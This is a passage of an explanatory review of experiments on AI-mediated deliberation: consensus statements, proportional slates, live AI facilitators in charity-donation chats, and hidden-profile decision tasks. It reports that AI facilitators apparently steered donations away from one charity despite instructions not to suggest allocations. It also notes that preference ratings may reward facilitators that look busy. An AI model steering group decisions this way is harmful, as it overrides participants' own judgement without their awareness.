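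The test covered only three sets of opinions, and no participants rated the resulting statements. Blair and Larson separately compared the likelihood score with ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion. The correlation improved as the model received more of each person's opinion, but it was fairly low even with the full text. A dull sentence can also be highly predictable. The method is a promising way to look for broadly acceptable text, but a statement's low perplexity doesn't yet show that the least satisfied member would endorse it.

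Blair and Larson also consider choosing a statement by lottery, with carefully set probabilities. Suppose three members want text X, two want text Y, and neither side gets any value from the other's choice. Maximising Nash welfare gives X a 60% chance and Y a 40% chance. The two who want Y could not do better by taking their two-fifths share of the probability and assigning it as they liked. The same holds for every other subgroup, so the lottery is in what economists call the core. The lottery is fair before the draw, but the group ends up with a single text that some members get no value from.

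### Several statements in proportion to their support

A group that only needs to record its views can use several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. If a group of 100 people has a slate of five statements, each statement should represent 20 people.

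The method assumes that a language model can predict how well any statement captures a person's view and can write new statements on request. For each statement, the 100 participants are ranked by how satisfied they would be with it. The method looks for the statement whose 20th-ranked person is most satisfied, assigns it to the top 20 people and removes them from the pool. It then repeats the process with those who remain. A statement that needed the approval of all 100 would be a lowest common denominator, while one aimed at a single person would please only that person.

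If the model's answers are perfect, the slate meets a standard called balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 people would all rate some new statement at 6 or more out of 7. Under this standard, at least one of them must already have a statement on the slate that they rate at 6 or more, though the other 19 might not.

Fish and colleagues collected views on abortion policy from 100 US residents and condensed them into five statements. They then asked a new sample of 100 people to rate the statements and matched each statement to 20 people. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

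This is a strong result about representation, and the second sample makes it more convincing. But the 84% summarizes individual ratings. The participants didn't discuss abortion with one another, and nobody had to change their position or accept a common policy. A slate can satisfy almost everyone because it leaves their disagreements in place. That is useful to an official who wants to know what the public thinks, but it isn't enough for a group that needs a single policy.

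The length of each statement matters too. In *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give the example of nine people who hold one view and one who holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side includes everybody but makes the split look even. Their method limits the total number of words in the slate and divides them in proportion to the size of each side, so the nine would get nine-tenths of the space.

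The tests used three sets of drug reviews and residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o scored how well each person's assigned statement matched what that person had written, on a scale from 1 to 6. The new method averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 and beat all four alternatives on every dataset, although two of its leads on the obesity drug reviews were not statistically significant. One alternative allowed five statements of any length. Together, these were two to three times longer than the word limit but scored worse, typically because some people were assigned a statement that fitted them very poorly.

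GPT-4o also helped to build the slates. Boehmer and colleagues used a different and more expensive scoring procedure for the evaluation, so that the slates wouldn't be judged by the same procedure used to build them. The two procedures agreed only weakly, which makes the evaluation more independent but also raises doubts about how well either one captures what people would say. Boehmer and colleagues didn't ask the people who wrote the reviews and suggestions what they thought of the slates.

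### Agreement without argument

All of these methods let a group produce a text without its members speaking to one another. Some democratic theorists think this leaves out much of what makes deliberation worthwhile. Participants in the Habermas Machine write to a system that never challenges them, whereas people who argue face to face have to give reasons to someone who may reject them, and can ask what an opponent means or discover that their own case is weak.

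Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that people should be able to recognise themselves in a representation of public opinion, and that it should come from a process in which they reflected on their views in light of other people's. They argue that existing tools achieve recognition, but that few invite much reflection. High endorsement is evidence of recognition. The Habermas Machine's criticism round does ask people to respond to others' views, but only in the form of a summary, and the people whose views it summarises can't reply.

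Revel and Pénigaud also deny that a group has a pre-existing collective will that the right method could find. Each procedure depends on choices about what counts as representative, so its output can suggest a direction but shouldn't bind anyone. Treating an AI-written statement as the group's decision would mistake one reasonable summary for the only correct one. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post on the Habermas Machine, accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

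In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that private mediation largely lacks the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people can build in person, and that a policy may fail in practice if the people who agreed to it don't trust one another. But they argue that privacy also has advantages, because people may be more candid when nobody in the group can judge them, and they can give their opinions anonymously. A written process can also include far more people, which matters to those who are affected by a decision but would never get to take part in person.

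The essay also cites surveys from the 2024 experiments, in which participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and frequently said that they had learned about other viewpoints. These answers suggest that people did not find the process empty or coercive. But individual ratings can't show whether members would have reasoned better, or kept to the agreement longer, if they had argued directly. The essay leaves open the empirical question of how much personal contact matters for good proposals and lasting acceptance.

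The 2024 experiments don't settle that question, because none of the comparison groups held a conversation. Participants in the condition without mediation read and rated one another's written opinions but couldn't reply. Their agreement didn't change, but that is weak evidence of what an ordinary discussion would have achieved.

The two sides are closer on how the statements should be used. Tessler and colleagues describe the system's outputs as proposals for people to criticise, revise and accept or reject, and say that the system isn't meant to produce binding policies on its own. They also warn that simply extending the method to very large groups and optimising for endorsement could produce short, bland statements with little content.

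Their suggested remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would draft a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every stage and see where a point had dropped out. These checks would matter for a minority spread thinly across the tables, since a view held by two people in every ten could disappear from most of the first statements and never reach the later rounds.

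Real stakes would also change how people behave. The system depends on participants reporting their opinions sincerely, and the essay notes that with repeated use, some might learn to misstate theirs to gain an advantage. Someone who wants a small change might demand a large one, expecting the system to settle on something in between. The resulting statement could still win high endorsement, but it would be a compromise between positions that some members never held.

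## Live facilitation that people prefer without agreeing more

The Habermas Machine experiments left open whether an AI can improve a live conversation. Parisi and colleagues tested this with 879 people, who chatted in groups of three about how to give away real money. Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, but agreement did not increase significantly, and each member's share of the conversation hardly changed. One charity received less money when an AI was present.

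### Five minutes to split a donation

In each round, three strangers under animal pseudonyms read about three charities from a list of nine. Each person privately divided a donation among the charities, for example 65%, 25% and 10%. They then chatted for five minutes and privately divided it again. The average of the three final splits was the group's decision. Every group played three rounds, each with a different kind of facilitation, so the kinds could be compared within the same group.

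The researchers divided $7,200 among the charities based on these decisions. To reward agreement, they ranked the groups by how closely their members' final splits matched and gave higher-ranked groups more influence over the money.

Study 1, with 204 people in 68 groups, compared three models as facilitators: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each had only a brief instruction to help the group explore its options and agree on an exact split. This study had no round without an AI.

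Study 2, with 675 people in 225 groups, included one. In each of the other two rounds, the same model followed a different set of instructions. As a summarising facilitator, it restated members' views, pointed out common themes and suggested next steps. As a questioning facilitator, a role Parisi and colleagues call principles-based, it watched for six problems, including uneven participation, hasty agreement and members ignoring each other's arguments. When it found a problem, it usually asked a short question. Both sets of instructions told the model not to suggest its own allocations.

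### Scoring agreement

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that researchers normally use to check whether several people classify the same material in the same way. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the members disagree about the same charity, and Dₑ is how much disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all their numbers. For percentages, both are averages of squared differences. Suppose Paul, Ines and Ruth divide a donation between an ocean charity, an orphanage and a forest charity, in that order.

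| | Before the chat | After the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | 70 / 20 / 10 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
| Ines | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Ruth | 30 / 50 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Dₒ | 444 | 44 |
| Dₑ | 750 | 550 |
| Alpha × 100 | 41 | 92 |

Before the chat, the friends' figures for the ocean charity differ by 20, 20 and 40 points, and the squares of those gaps average 800. The averages for the other two charities are 467 and 67, and the mean of all three averages, Dₒ, is 444. Dₑ is the average squared gap between all pairs of the nine numbers, whichever charity they belong to, and it comes to 750. Alpha is therefore 1 − 444/750, or 0.41. Parisi and colleagues put alpha on a scale from 0 to 100, so the friends score 41 before the chat and 92 after it.

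Because alpha compares disagreement with the overall spread of the numbers, it can be low when members choose similar, nearly equal splits. If the friends had chosen 40/30/30, 30/40/30 and 30/30/40, no two of them would be more than ten points apart on any charity, as was also true after the chat, but alpha would be −0.33 instead of 0.92. If all three chose exact thirds, the formula would divide zero by zero. A facilitator that encouraged even compromises could therefore look worse than it was. But simpler measures, such as the fall in the standard deviation of members' allocations, also differed little between conditions in Study 2, so this probably doesn't explain the main result.

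### Agreement with and without the AI

Conversation alone did a great deal. In Study 2, five minutes without an AI raised the average consensus score from 51.8 to 80.7.

| Study 2, averages per round unless stated | No AI | Summarising | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Consensus after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain in consensus | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
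| Score that a quarter of discussions did not exceed | 72.3 | 68.8 | 56.7 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Felt heard (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in members' turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the AI | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Groups gained 2.9 points more with the summarising facilitator than without an AI, and 2.5 points less with the questioning one. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper describes the effects of facilitation as consistently positive, but the questioning facilitator's average doesn't fit that description.

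Study 2 could have missed a modest benefit. Researchers often express an effect as d, which here is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across groups. The standard formula for the number of groups needed to detect it is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / d)²

The value of z₁ depends on how strictly the researchers guard against false alarms, and z₂ on how likely they want to be to detect a real effect. For an 80% chance of detection, z₂ is 0.84. Allowing for three comparisons in Study 1 and two in Study 2, z₁ is 2.39 and 2.24. Parisi and colleagues planned to detect effects of 0.35 and 0.19, which by this formula takes 86 and 264 groups, and they recruited about that many. They then had to exclude every group that lost a member partway through. For the 68 and 225 groups that finished, the smallest effects the studies could reliably detect were

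Study 1: (2.39 + 0.84) / √68 ≈ 0.39

Study 2: (2.24 + 0.84) / √225 ≈ 0.21

That is roughly 19 and 9 points on the consensus scale, assuming a group's gains in different rounds are unrelated. Under the same assumption, the results of Study 2 are compatible with a summarising facilitator changing the gain by anywhere from −3 to +9 points, and a questioning facilitator by anywhere from −8 to +3. These results make a large benefit unlikely in this task, but a small one is still possible. Study 1 was less sensitive. Its average gains ranged from 17.3 points with GPT-5 mini to 27.9 with Haiku, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably.

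The task also left little room for an AI to increase agreement. Without one, the median score after discussion was already 100, so about half the groups finished in complete agreement. The reward contributed to this, since a group gained influence by agreeing on any split at all. In one chat without an AI, a member listed the shares she had chosen, and the other two accepted them within about a minute. The reward applied in every round, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but it gave people a strong reason to agree with or without help.

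Still, a quarter of the discussions without an AI scored 72.3 or less, and a good facilitator might have helped those groups. The cutoff for the lowest quarter was lower with both facilitators, most clearly with the questioning one. Part of the reason may be that the questioning facilitator was instructed to slow some groups down. It most often diagnosed groups as having agreed too quickly or without giving reasons, which it did 636 times. In a five-minute chat, a question about reasons can use up the time a group needs to settle on numbers. In one published transcript, all three members had put the women's charity first. The facilitator kept asking about the reasons for their splits and how they felt about each other's ideas, and time ran out before they had agreed on a split.

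Facilitation may have a larger effect where people disagree more or know different things. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 391 small groups in which some participants first reflected on their views with a chatbot that didn't push them in any direction. Their later discussions scored higher on an index of deliberative quality, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no reflection and 0.27 compared with reflecting alone, and the benefit was largest in groups that disagreed. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the experiment measured the quality of the discussion and the AI helped beforehand rather than during it. In the hidden-profile task that Córdova and colleagues used, where group members held different information, groups with a facilitator voted unanimously more often.

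The researchers used three small, fast models from 2025 in Study 1 and ran them without extended reasoning so that they could keep up with the chat. The much stronger models available now might judge better when to speak, but it's unclear from the study whether that would bring groups closer together or only make people like the facilitator more.

### Preferred, but not rated higher

At the end of Study 2, participants preferred rounds with AI facilitation to rounds without it more often than chance would explain. This was also true when the researchers counted only choices shared by at least two members of a group.

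Yet the ratings people gave right after each round hardly differed. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in all three conditions. People felt no more heard with an AI present, and they didn't think their group had worked together any better. According to the paper's abstract, participants reported greater trust in the process when facilitators were influencing the outcome, but no survey question in its appendix is directly about trust.

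Both measures are per-person ratings, but only the direct comparison favoured the AI. Scores of 4.5 out of 5 leave little room to rise, so the comparison may have revealed a real but small difference in how the rounds felt. Asking people to compare rounds may also have drawn their attention to the AI, the most obvious difference between them. Preference training usually uses comparisons, so a developer who trained on these choices would reward facilitation even though satisfaction and agreement had stayed about the same.

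Study 1 shows what such training might favour. Participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Haiku, and they rated Haiku lower for making the discussion productive, at 3.1 against 4.1 and 4.2. Haiku wrote 226 words per round, while the other two wrote 539 and 579. But participants in the Haiku groups sent slightly more messages, felt slightly more heard, and had the highest average gain in agreement, though most of these advantages are small enough to be due to chance. People may have judged the facilitators partly by how much work they could see them doing. A model that stays quiet while a group manages on its own would then be rated poorly.

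The preference may also fade. Participants had only a few five-minute chats with the facilitators, and Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may explain part of the appeal. Even after these short chats, the most common request in comments about the summarising facilitator, made 71 times, was for it to interrupt less, although another 39 comments asked for more active guidance.

People who said that the allocations mattered to them were also less likely to prefer the round without an AI (a correlation of −0.32) and somewhat more likely to choose the questioning facilitator (0.22). Groups of more invested people may have gained less agreement when they had no facilitator, but the evidence was weak. If a larger study confirmed this, the people who cared most would tend to prefer the rounds in which their groups gained more agreement. However, the researchers didn't design the study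 to test this, and correlations can't show that facilitation caused the difference.

### Feeling included and taking part

People who preferred an AI facilitator often said that it had included everyone. The researchers counted 90 such comments about the summarising version and 106 about the questioning one, which made inclusion the most common theme across the two. It came second for each version separately, behind the structure that the summaries gave and the thinking that the questions prompted. Nobody who preferred the round without an AI gave inclusion as a reason. Those participants more often said that their group already agreed, a theme the researchers counted 239 times.

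The AI barely changed how evenly group members participated, as measured by message counts. For each group, the researchers calculated the variance in the number of messages its three members sent, which is zero when everyone sends the same number. It averaged 2.22 without an AI, 2.39 with summaries and 2.14 with questions. These differences are smaller than the figures' margins of error. Córdova and colleagues likewise found that facilitation left inequality in members' word counts about the same.

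The groups had little inequality to remove. With 15 messages between three people, a variance of 2.22 means members typically differed from the average of five by about one and a half messages. If the writer of each message were chosen at random, the variance would average at least 3.3. The participants were strangers of equal standing with the same information and a simple task, so they had little reason to defer to anyone. A meeting with a talkative manager would be a much better test.

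The questioning facilitator chose to invite quiet members to speak 251 times in 225 discussions, though it didn't send a message every time it identified a problem. Someone who saw such an invitation could reasonably report that the AI had tried to include everyone, even if the quiet member then wrote only "fine with me". Parisi and colleagues call the gap between these impressions and the turn counts an illusion of inclusion.

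That may go too far, because turn counts can miss real improvements in how well people are heard. Suppose Ruth sends three messages in each of two discussions. In the first, the others ignore her point about cost. In the second, the facilitator asks them to respond to it, and they change the plan. The variance in turns could be the same in both discussions. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), a study of AI feedback on team meetings, similarly calls balanced speaking time an imperfect proxy for inclusion.

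But no other measure in the study by Parisi and colleagues shows a gain. The closest was a question about feeling heard, where the average was slightly lower with an AI, though near the top of the scale in every condition. People praised the AI for inclusion when explaining a choice they had already made, and an AI that "made sure everyone was heard" is easy to approve of. To find out whether quieter members gained influence, researchers would need to check whether others responded to those members' proposals and whether the proposals affected the final split.

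People can also feel less included when the balance of participation hasn't changed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments in which a bot contributed arguments to online discussions without affecting participation balance. In the second experiment, people thought they had less opportunity to take part when the bot was present, whether it appeared as a moderator or an ordinary participant, and whether or not it was labeled as AI. This effect did not appear in the first experiment. People may feel included by a bot that welcomes them and crowded by one that argues, even if neither changes members' shares of the conversation.

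In Study 2, the summarising facilitator wrote 59% of all the words in its discussions, and the questioning facilitator wrote 48%. In Study 1, the figure was 65% for Haiku and more than 80% for the other two. Groups in Study 2 sent about one message fewer per round when an AI was present, but members' total word count fell only slightly, from 134 to 128 with summaries and to 132 with questions. The AI's text mostly added to the conversation, so members had more to read in the same five minutes.

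### Where the money went

Groups can score 100 by agreeing on different splits, so Parisi and colleagues also compared each charity's average share with and without an AI. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the questioning facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Each round had three charities, making the average share 33%, so the larger drop is about a sixth of the average share.

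This looks like steering, even though both facilitators had instructions not to suggest allocations. Gemini may also have steered its groups in Study 1, where they gave more to the International Fund for Animal Welfare than groups without an AI did. But Study 1 itself had no groups without an AI, so this comparison relies on different participants.

The steering analysis was exploratory, and the researchers hadn't chosen the sample size with it in mind. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 comparisons in Study 2, and some would differ by chance. The reported probability of a chance result for the women's charity is below 0.001, low enough to remain significant after correcting for 18 tests. But that probability is too low if the calculation treated the three members of a group as independent, because people who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same numbers. Donations to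 this charity fell with both facilitators, but the two results aren't independent because both were compared with the same groups without an AI. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the charity, both comparisons would show a drop.

If the shift is real, it may have started with summaries, as Parisi and colleagues suggest. Suppose Paul proposes 80% for the ocean charity while Ines and Ruth each have about 40% in mind. In an ordinary chat, his message might scroll out of sight. A facilitator that restates the figure and asks the others what they think brings it back, and may make it seem like the group's working proposal. Ines might then offer 55% as a compromise. Psychologists call this anchoring, when people's numerical judgements move towards a number they have recently seen. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) found sizeable effects even from anchors well outside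 the range of people's usual estimates. The effects weakened but were still detectable up to two weeks later.

The transcripts show that facilitators do repeat members' numbers. The words they used most often in discussions of the two charities include "split" and "proposed", along with particular figures. In a Gemini discussion, one member suggested giving half each to two animal charities and nothing to an orphans' charity, and the facilitator kept restating that split until all three members had accepted it. The explanation depends on this behaviour, and the International Fund for Animal Welfare was one of the charities that gained. But the group might well have reached the same split without the facilitator, because another member had already leaned that way and the third wrote afterwards that this had been their thinking too.

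Other transcripts fit less well. In a discussion with Haiku, one member wanted 70% for a charity and another proposed 40%. By the time the AI wrote its recap, a third member had backed 40% and the first was asking about it. The outlier gave way, and the AI confirmed a decision that people had nearly made. GPT-5 mini did more than summarise. It opened with three possible splits of its own, then repeatedly averaged the members' proposals. When one member asked for 70% for aid to Sudan, the AI raised its suggested share from 45% to 52%. The outlier moved the proposal in this case, but the group never agreed on a final split.

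The two published Study 2 discussions with a facilitator also fit this explanation poorly. The AI summarised priorities in one and asked about reasons in the other, but it didn't repeat a member's percentages in either. Members also restate numbers without an AI, as in one unfacilitated chat where a member repeated another's split in full just before everyone accepted it.

The size of the shifts is also evidence against summaries as the cause. The women's charity lost more with the questioning facilitator, which summarised less. Repeating outliers would consistently lower a charity's share only if the unusual proposals for it were mostly low, since repeating a high one should raise it. The researchers also found larger shifts for charities whose allocations varied more from person to person, and suggest that these charities had more outliers. But averages of more variable numbers also differ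 more by chance, so the same pattern could appear without any steering.

Another possible cause is that a facilitator that keeps asking for reasons might favour charities whose work is easy to describe. In a chat without an AI, one participant complained that the women's charity was too vague and wanted to know what the money would pay for. If many people had similar doubts, questions about reasons could have brought them out and lowered the charity's share. The facilitator would still be steering the group, but some groups might welcome that. The study doesn't test this explanation.

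AI summaries do not always favour unusual views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that the models it tested tended to under-represent minority positions when summarising large public deliberations. The Habermas Machine's revised statements, by contrast, gave minorities more than their proportional weight. A single striking percentage may be easier to include in a summary than a minority's argument, so a facilitator could amplify the percentage and neglect the argument in the same discussion.

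Comparing two summarising facilitators that differ only in whether they repeat members' numbers would directly test whether anchoring causes the shift. If the shift disappeared without the numbers, anchoring would be the likely explanation, and developers could reduce it simply by leaving them out. If the shift remained, developers would need to examine which reasons the AI mentioned and which questions it asked.

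## Group decisions that have a right answer

There is no correct way to split a donation, so the charity study could not show whether an AI helps groups decide well. Researchers can test that with a hidden profile, a task in which no member starts with all the facts, but the full set makes one option best. Two experiments from 2026 compared groups doing such tasks with and without an AI facilitator. In the first, the AI got groups to share more facts, but they chose no better. In the second, many more groups found the right answer with the AI. In both, members rated their group's discussion about the same with an AI as without one.

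### How a group can miss what its members know

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. Thirty short facts described the cities, ten for each. An advantage counted as one point, a drawback as minus one and a neutral fact as zero. Each member went by a colour name and received a different selection of 14 or 15 of the facts.

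| Facts counted | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue's facts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Green's facts | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Orange's facts | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Pink's facts | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Red's facts | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Eldoron is well ahead when all the facts are combined, but Myloria comes first on the facts each member has. Every member knows Eldoron's one drawback, its humidity, but five of its seven advantages appear on only one member's list. Only Red has read that it is a top tourist destination, and only Orange has read that its public transport is easy to use. At least two members know each of Myloria's advantages, but two of its three drawbacks each appear on only one member's list.

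If the group discusses only the facts that two or more members know, Myloria leads by 4 points to 1. Seven other facts each appear on only one member's list, and each would narrow Myloria's lead or extend Eldoron's by one point. The group has to hear at least four of them for Eldoron to take the lead. Blue holds three of the seven, and Orange and Red hold two each. If Blue and Orange don't share theirs, the group will hear at most Red's two, and Myloria will still be ahead.

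Groups usually miss the best option when each member has only some of the facts. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) describes the first such experiment, run by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985. In it, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when each member had some of them. Groups often compare preferences and decide before going through the evidence. When they do discuss it, facts that several people know are more likely to come up, and speakers tend to repeat facts that support the option they already like.

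A task with an objective answer is the cleanest way to compare ratings with results, because researchers can score the decision without asking for anyone's opinion. In the city task, though, the "right" answer assumes that every fact counts equally. Alsobay and colleagues had 119 other people rate the facts, and most facts came across as intended, but nobody told the groups to add up points. A group that worried more about humidity than tourism might reasonably have chosen another city.

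### More facts, the same decisions

In the experiment, 1,475 participants in 281 groups discussed the cities by text for ten minutes. A quarter of the groups had no help. Another quarter saw one message at the start urging them to share everything they knew. The rest had a facilitator, either an extra participant or GPT-4o. Both kinds had the same instructions, to make sure everyone spoke and to keep a running score of pros and cons. Neither received any facts about the cities. The AI wrote every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

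| Share of groups in which… | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every member contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| the facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| the group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. They didn't send more messages. The AI addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Much of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing.

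Yet 23% of the groups with the AI chose Eldoron, against 31% of those without help. The difference is not statistically significant. With 70 groups in each condition, the results are compatible with the AI lowering the share of correct groups by up to 23 percentage points or raising it by up to 6.

One reason is that the extra facts hardly changed which city the shared information favored. If each group had chosen by adding up the facts its members mentioned, 63% of groups with the AI would have chosen Eldoron, compared with 60% of groups without help. Groups with the AI spread their attention more evenly over the three cities, and a new fact about Cragnio raised the number of facts shared as much as a new advantage of Eldoron did. A developer who judged a facilitator by that number could see steady improvement while groups got no closer to the right answer.

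Groups also made poor use of the facts they had. In every condition, far fewer groups chose Eldoron than the facts they had discussed would support. Their choices followed facts about Myloria more closely than those about Eldoron. Each extra point for Eldoron was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of choosing it over Myloria, and each extra point for Myloria with roughly half the odds. This may be because people who arrive favouring Myloria give its merits more weight, but the experiment can't confirm that.

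People's ratings of their groups reflected none of this. In all four conditions, they reported high success, low frustration and a productive discussion, although 69% to 79% of groups had picked the wrong city. More than three-quarters of members said they would rather repeat the task with the same group than with a new one.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the AI 0.41 points above the human facilitators for encouraging people to share information and 0.59 points above them for summarising. They also found it more distracting, by 0.38 points. Some liked the way it called on people by name, while others felt singled out or rushed. The ratings are accurate in that the AI did draw out more facts, but they are not evidence about the quality of the decision.

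When Alsobay and colleagues asked participants which kind of facilitation they would want next time, participants tended to choose the kind they had just had, even if that was no facilitation. Each had tried only one kind, unlike participants in the charity study. A company might therefore find strong support for an AI facilitator if it surveyed existing users, but little demand if it surveyed groups that had never used one. Neither survey would provide much evidence about which groups made better decisions.

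### A facilitator that raised accuracy

Córdova and colleagues asked 414 people, in 138 groups of three, to choose a candidate for a professorship. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. All three members saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

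| Exceptional ratings on… | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| the first member's sheet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| the second member's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| the third member's sheet | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A different candidate leads on each member's sheet. The right candidate leads on the first member's, but that member can't be sure the candidate is right, because the others may have ratings that would put B or C ahead.

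The facilitator ran on GPT-5 and chose when to post. After new messages arrived, the model scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by arguing against the option the group seemed to be settling on. If the highest score exceeded 70 out of 100, the model wrote the message, but the system discarded it if someone posted while the model was writing it. The model had access to the candidates' ratings only through what members wrote.

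Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate. The AI either wrote to the whole group or messaged members privately, and in each version 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) did so. The gain across both versions was 24 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 7 to 41. That range does not overlap with the one for the city task, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the two experiments had different results. But Córdova and colleagues excluded 48 other groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. If that happened more often to struggling groups in one condition, it could have distorted the comparison.

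Part of the gain may reflect agreement rather than knowledge. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, so two votes for A and one for B was a failure. The odds of a unanimous vote, whether for A or another candidate, were more than four times as high in groups with the AI. Still, a group that picked one member's starting favourite at random and all voted for it would be right only a third of the time, and more than half of the groups with the AI were right.

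Córdova and colleagues worked out how many members of each group had enough information by the end, from their own sheet and what others had said, to tell that A had the most exceptional ratings. When all three did, 9 of 15 groups without the AI (60%) voted for A, against 23 of 31 with it (74%). When only one did, 5 of 20 groups without the AI (25%) voted for A, against 19 of 45 with it (42%). Groups with the AI did better even when their members knew about as much, which suggests that it helped them use information as well as share it. However, the numbers are small and the analysis was exploratory.

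### Private and public messages

The two versions of the facilitator seem to have reached the same accuracy in different ways. Groups with the public facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without an AI. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which is not clearly different from 1.7. But for a given number of messages and attributes discussed, they repeated facts everyone already knew about half as often as groups without an AI.

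Participants gave the public facilitator higher average ratings on all eight questions about its usefulness, and every difference was statistically significant except the one for raising useful alternatives. The largest difference, 0.56 points on a five-point scale, was in whether people felt that they were collaborating with the AI. Despite the higher ratings, accuracy was the same across versions in this sample. With 46 groups per version, however, a true difference of 20 points in accuracy in either direction is still possible.

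Groups without an AI had no facilitator to rate, so this survey could only compare the two AI designs. All participants answered questions about how well the discussion flowed, whether the group had pooled information and weighed the options, and how demanding the task was, but their answers did not differ significantly between conditions. A developer who relied on these answers would have seen no reason to add the facilitator, although it raised the share of groups that answered correctly by 24 percentage points. Ratings of the group also differed little between conditions in the city experiment, so the developer could not have used them to determine which of the two AIs was worth having.

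### Why the experiments came out differently

The designs differ in at least nine ways that could matter.

| | City task | Hiring task |
|---|---|---|
| Group and time | Five people, ten minutes | Three people, at least five minutes |
| Members' own facts favour | The same wrong city | Three different candidates, one of them right |
| Rule for the best option | Left to the group's judgement | Most exceptional ratings |
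| Payment | Flat | Bonus if all vote for the right candidate |
| A group is correct if | Most members report the right city | All members vote for the right candidate |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing of the AI's messages | Every 90 seconds, and on request | When a message seems likely to help |
| AI argues against an early consensus | No | Yes |
| AI knows what kind of facts members hold | No | Yes |

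Members' initial preferences are the best-supported explanation for why groups miss the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot to hire in a hidden profile task, where each member had only some of the facts. They grouped the students by their initial preferences. When all three preferred the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose the right one. When they preferred different wrong candidates, 26% did. The figure rose to 62% when members disagreed and one already preferred the right candidate. All 19 groups in which every member had all the facts chose correctly.

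Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while the other groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. As a result, the groups that disagreed said more about the right candidate, which largely explained their better decisions. One group that agreed from the start exchanged no facts.

*The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, by Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, reports an earlier experiment with a task similar to the hiring one, in which three people chose among three candidates for a professorship. Half of the groups whose members all preferred different candidates at the start chose the right one, but none of the groups that began in agreement did. In 1985, Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit from disagreement when they gave two members of a group facts favouring one wrong option and two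 others facts favouring another.

In the city task, everyone's facts favour Myloria, so the groups resemble those that began in agreement. Groups without an AI were right about a third of the time in both experiments, so different favourites probably did not make the hiring task easier by themselves. They may instead have affected how much a facilitator could do. When each candidate already has a supporter, a request for information brings out arguments for all three. In the city task, members could answer such a request with a fact about Eldoron without anyone arguing for that city.

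The stated rule may also have made the AI's summaries more useful. In the hiring task, the summaries listed how many exceptional ratings members had mentioned for each candidate, and that count determines the answer. In the city task, the AI could list pros and cons, but members still had to decide how much each one mattered. Participants in the hiring task also had more reason to care about the count, because they stood to gain $1.50 each by getting the answer right.

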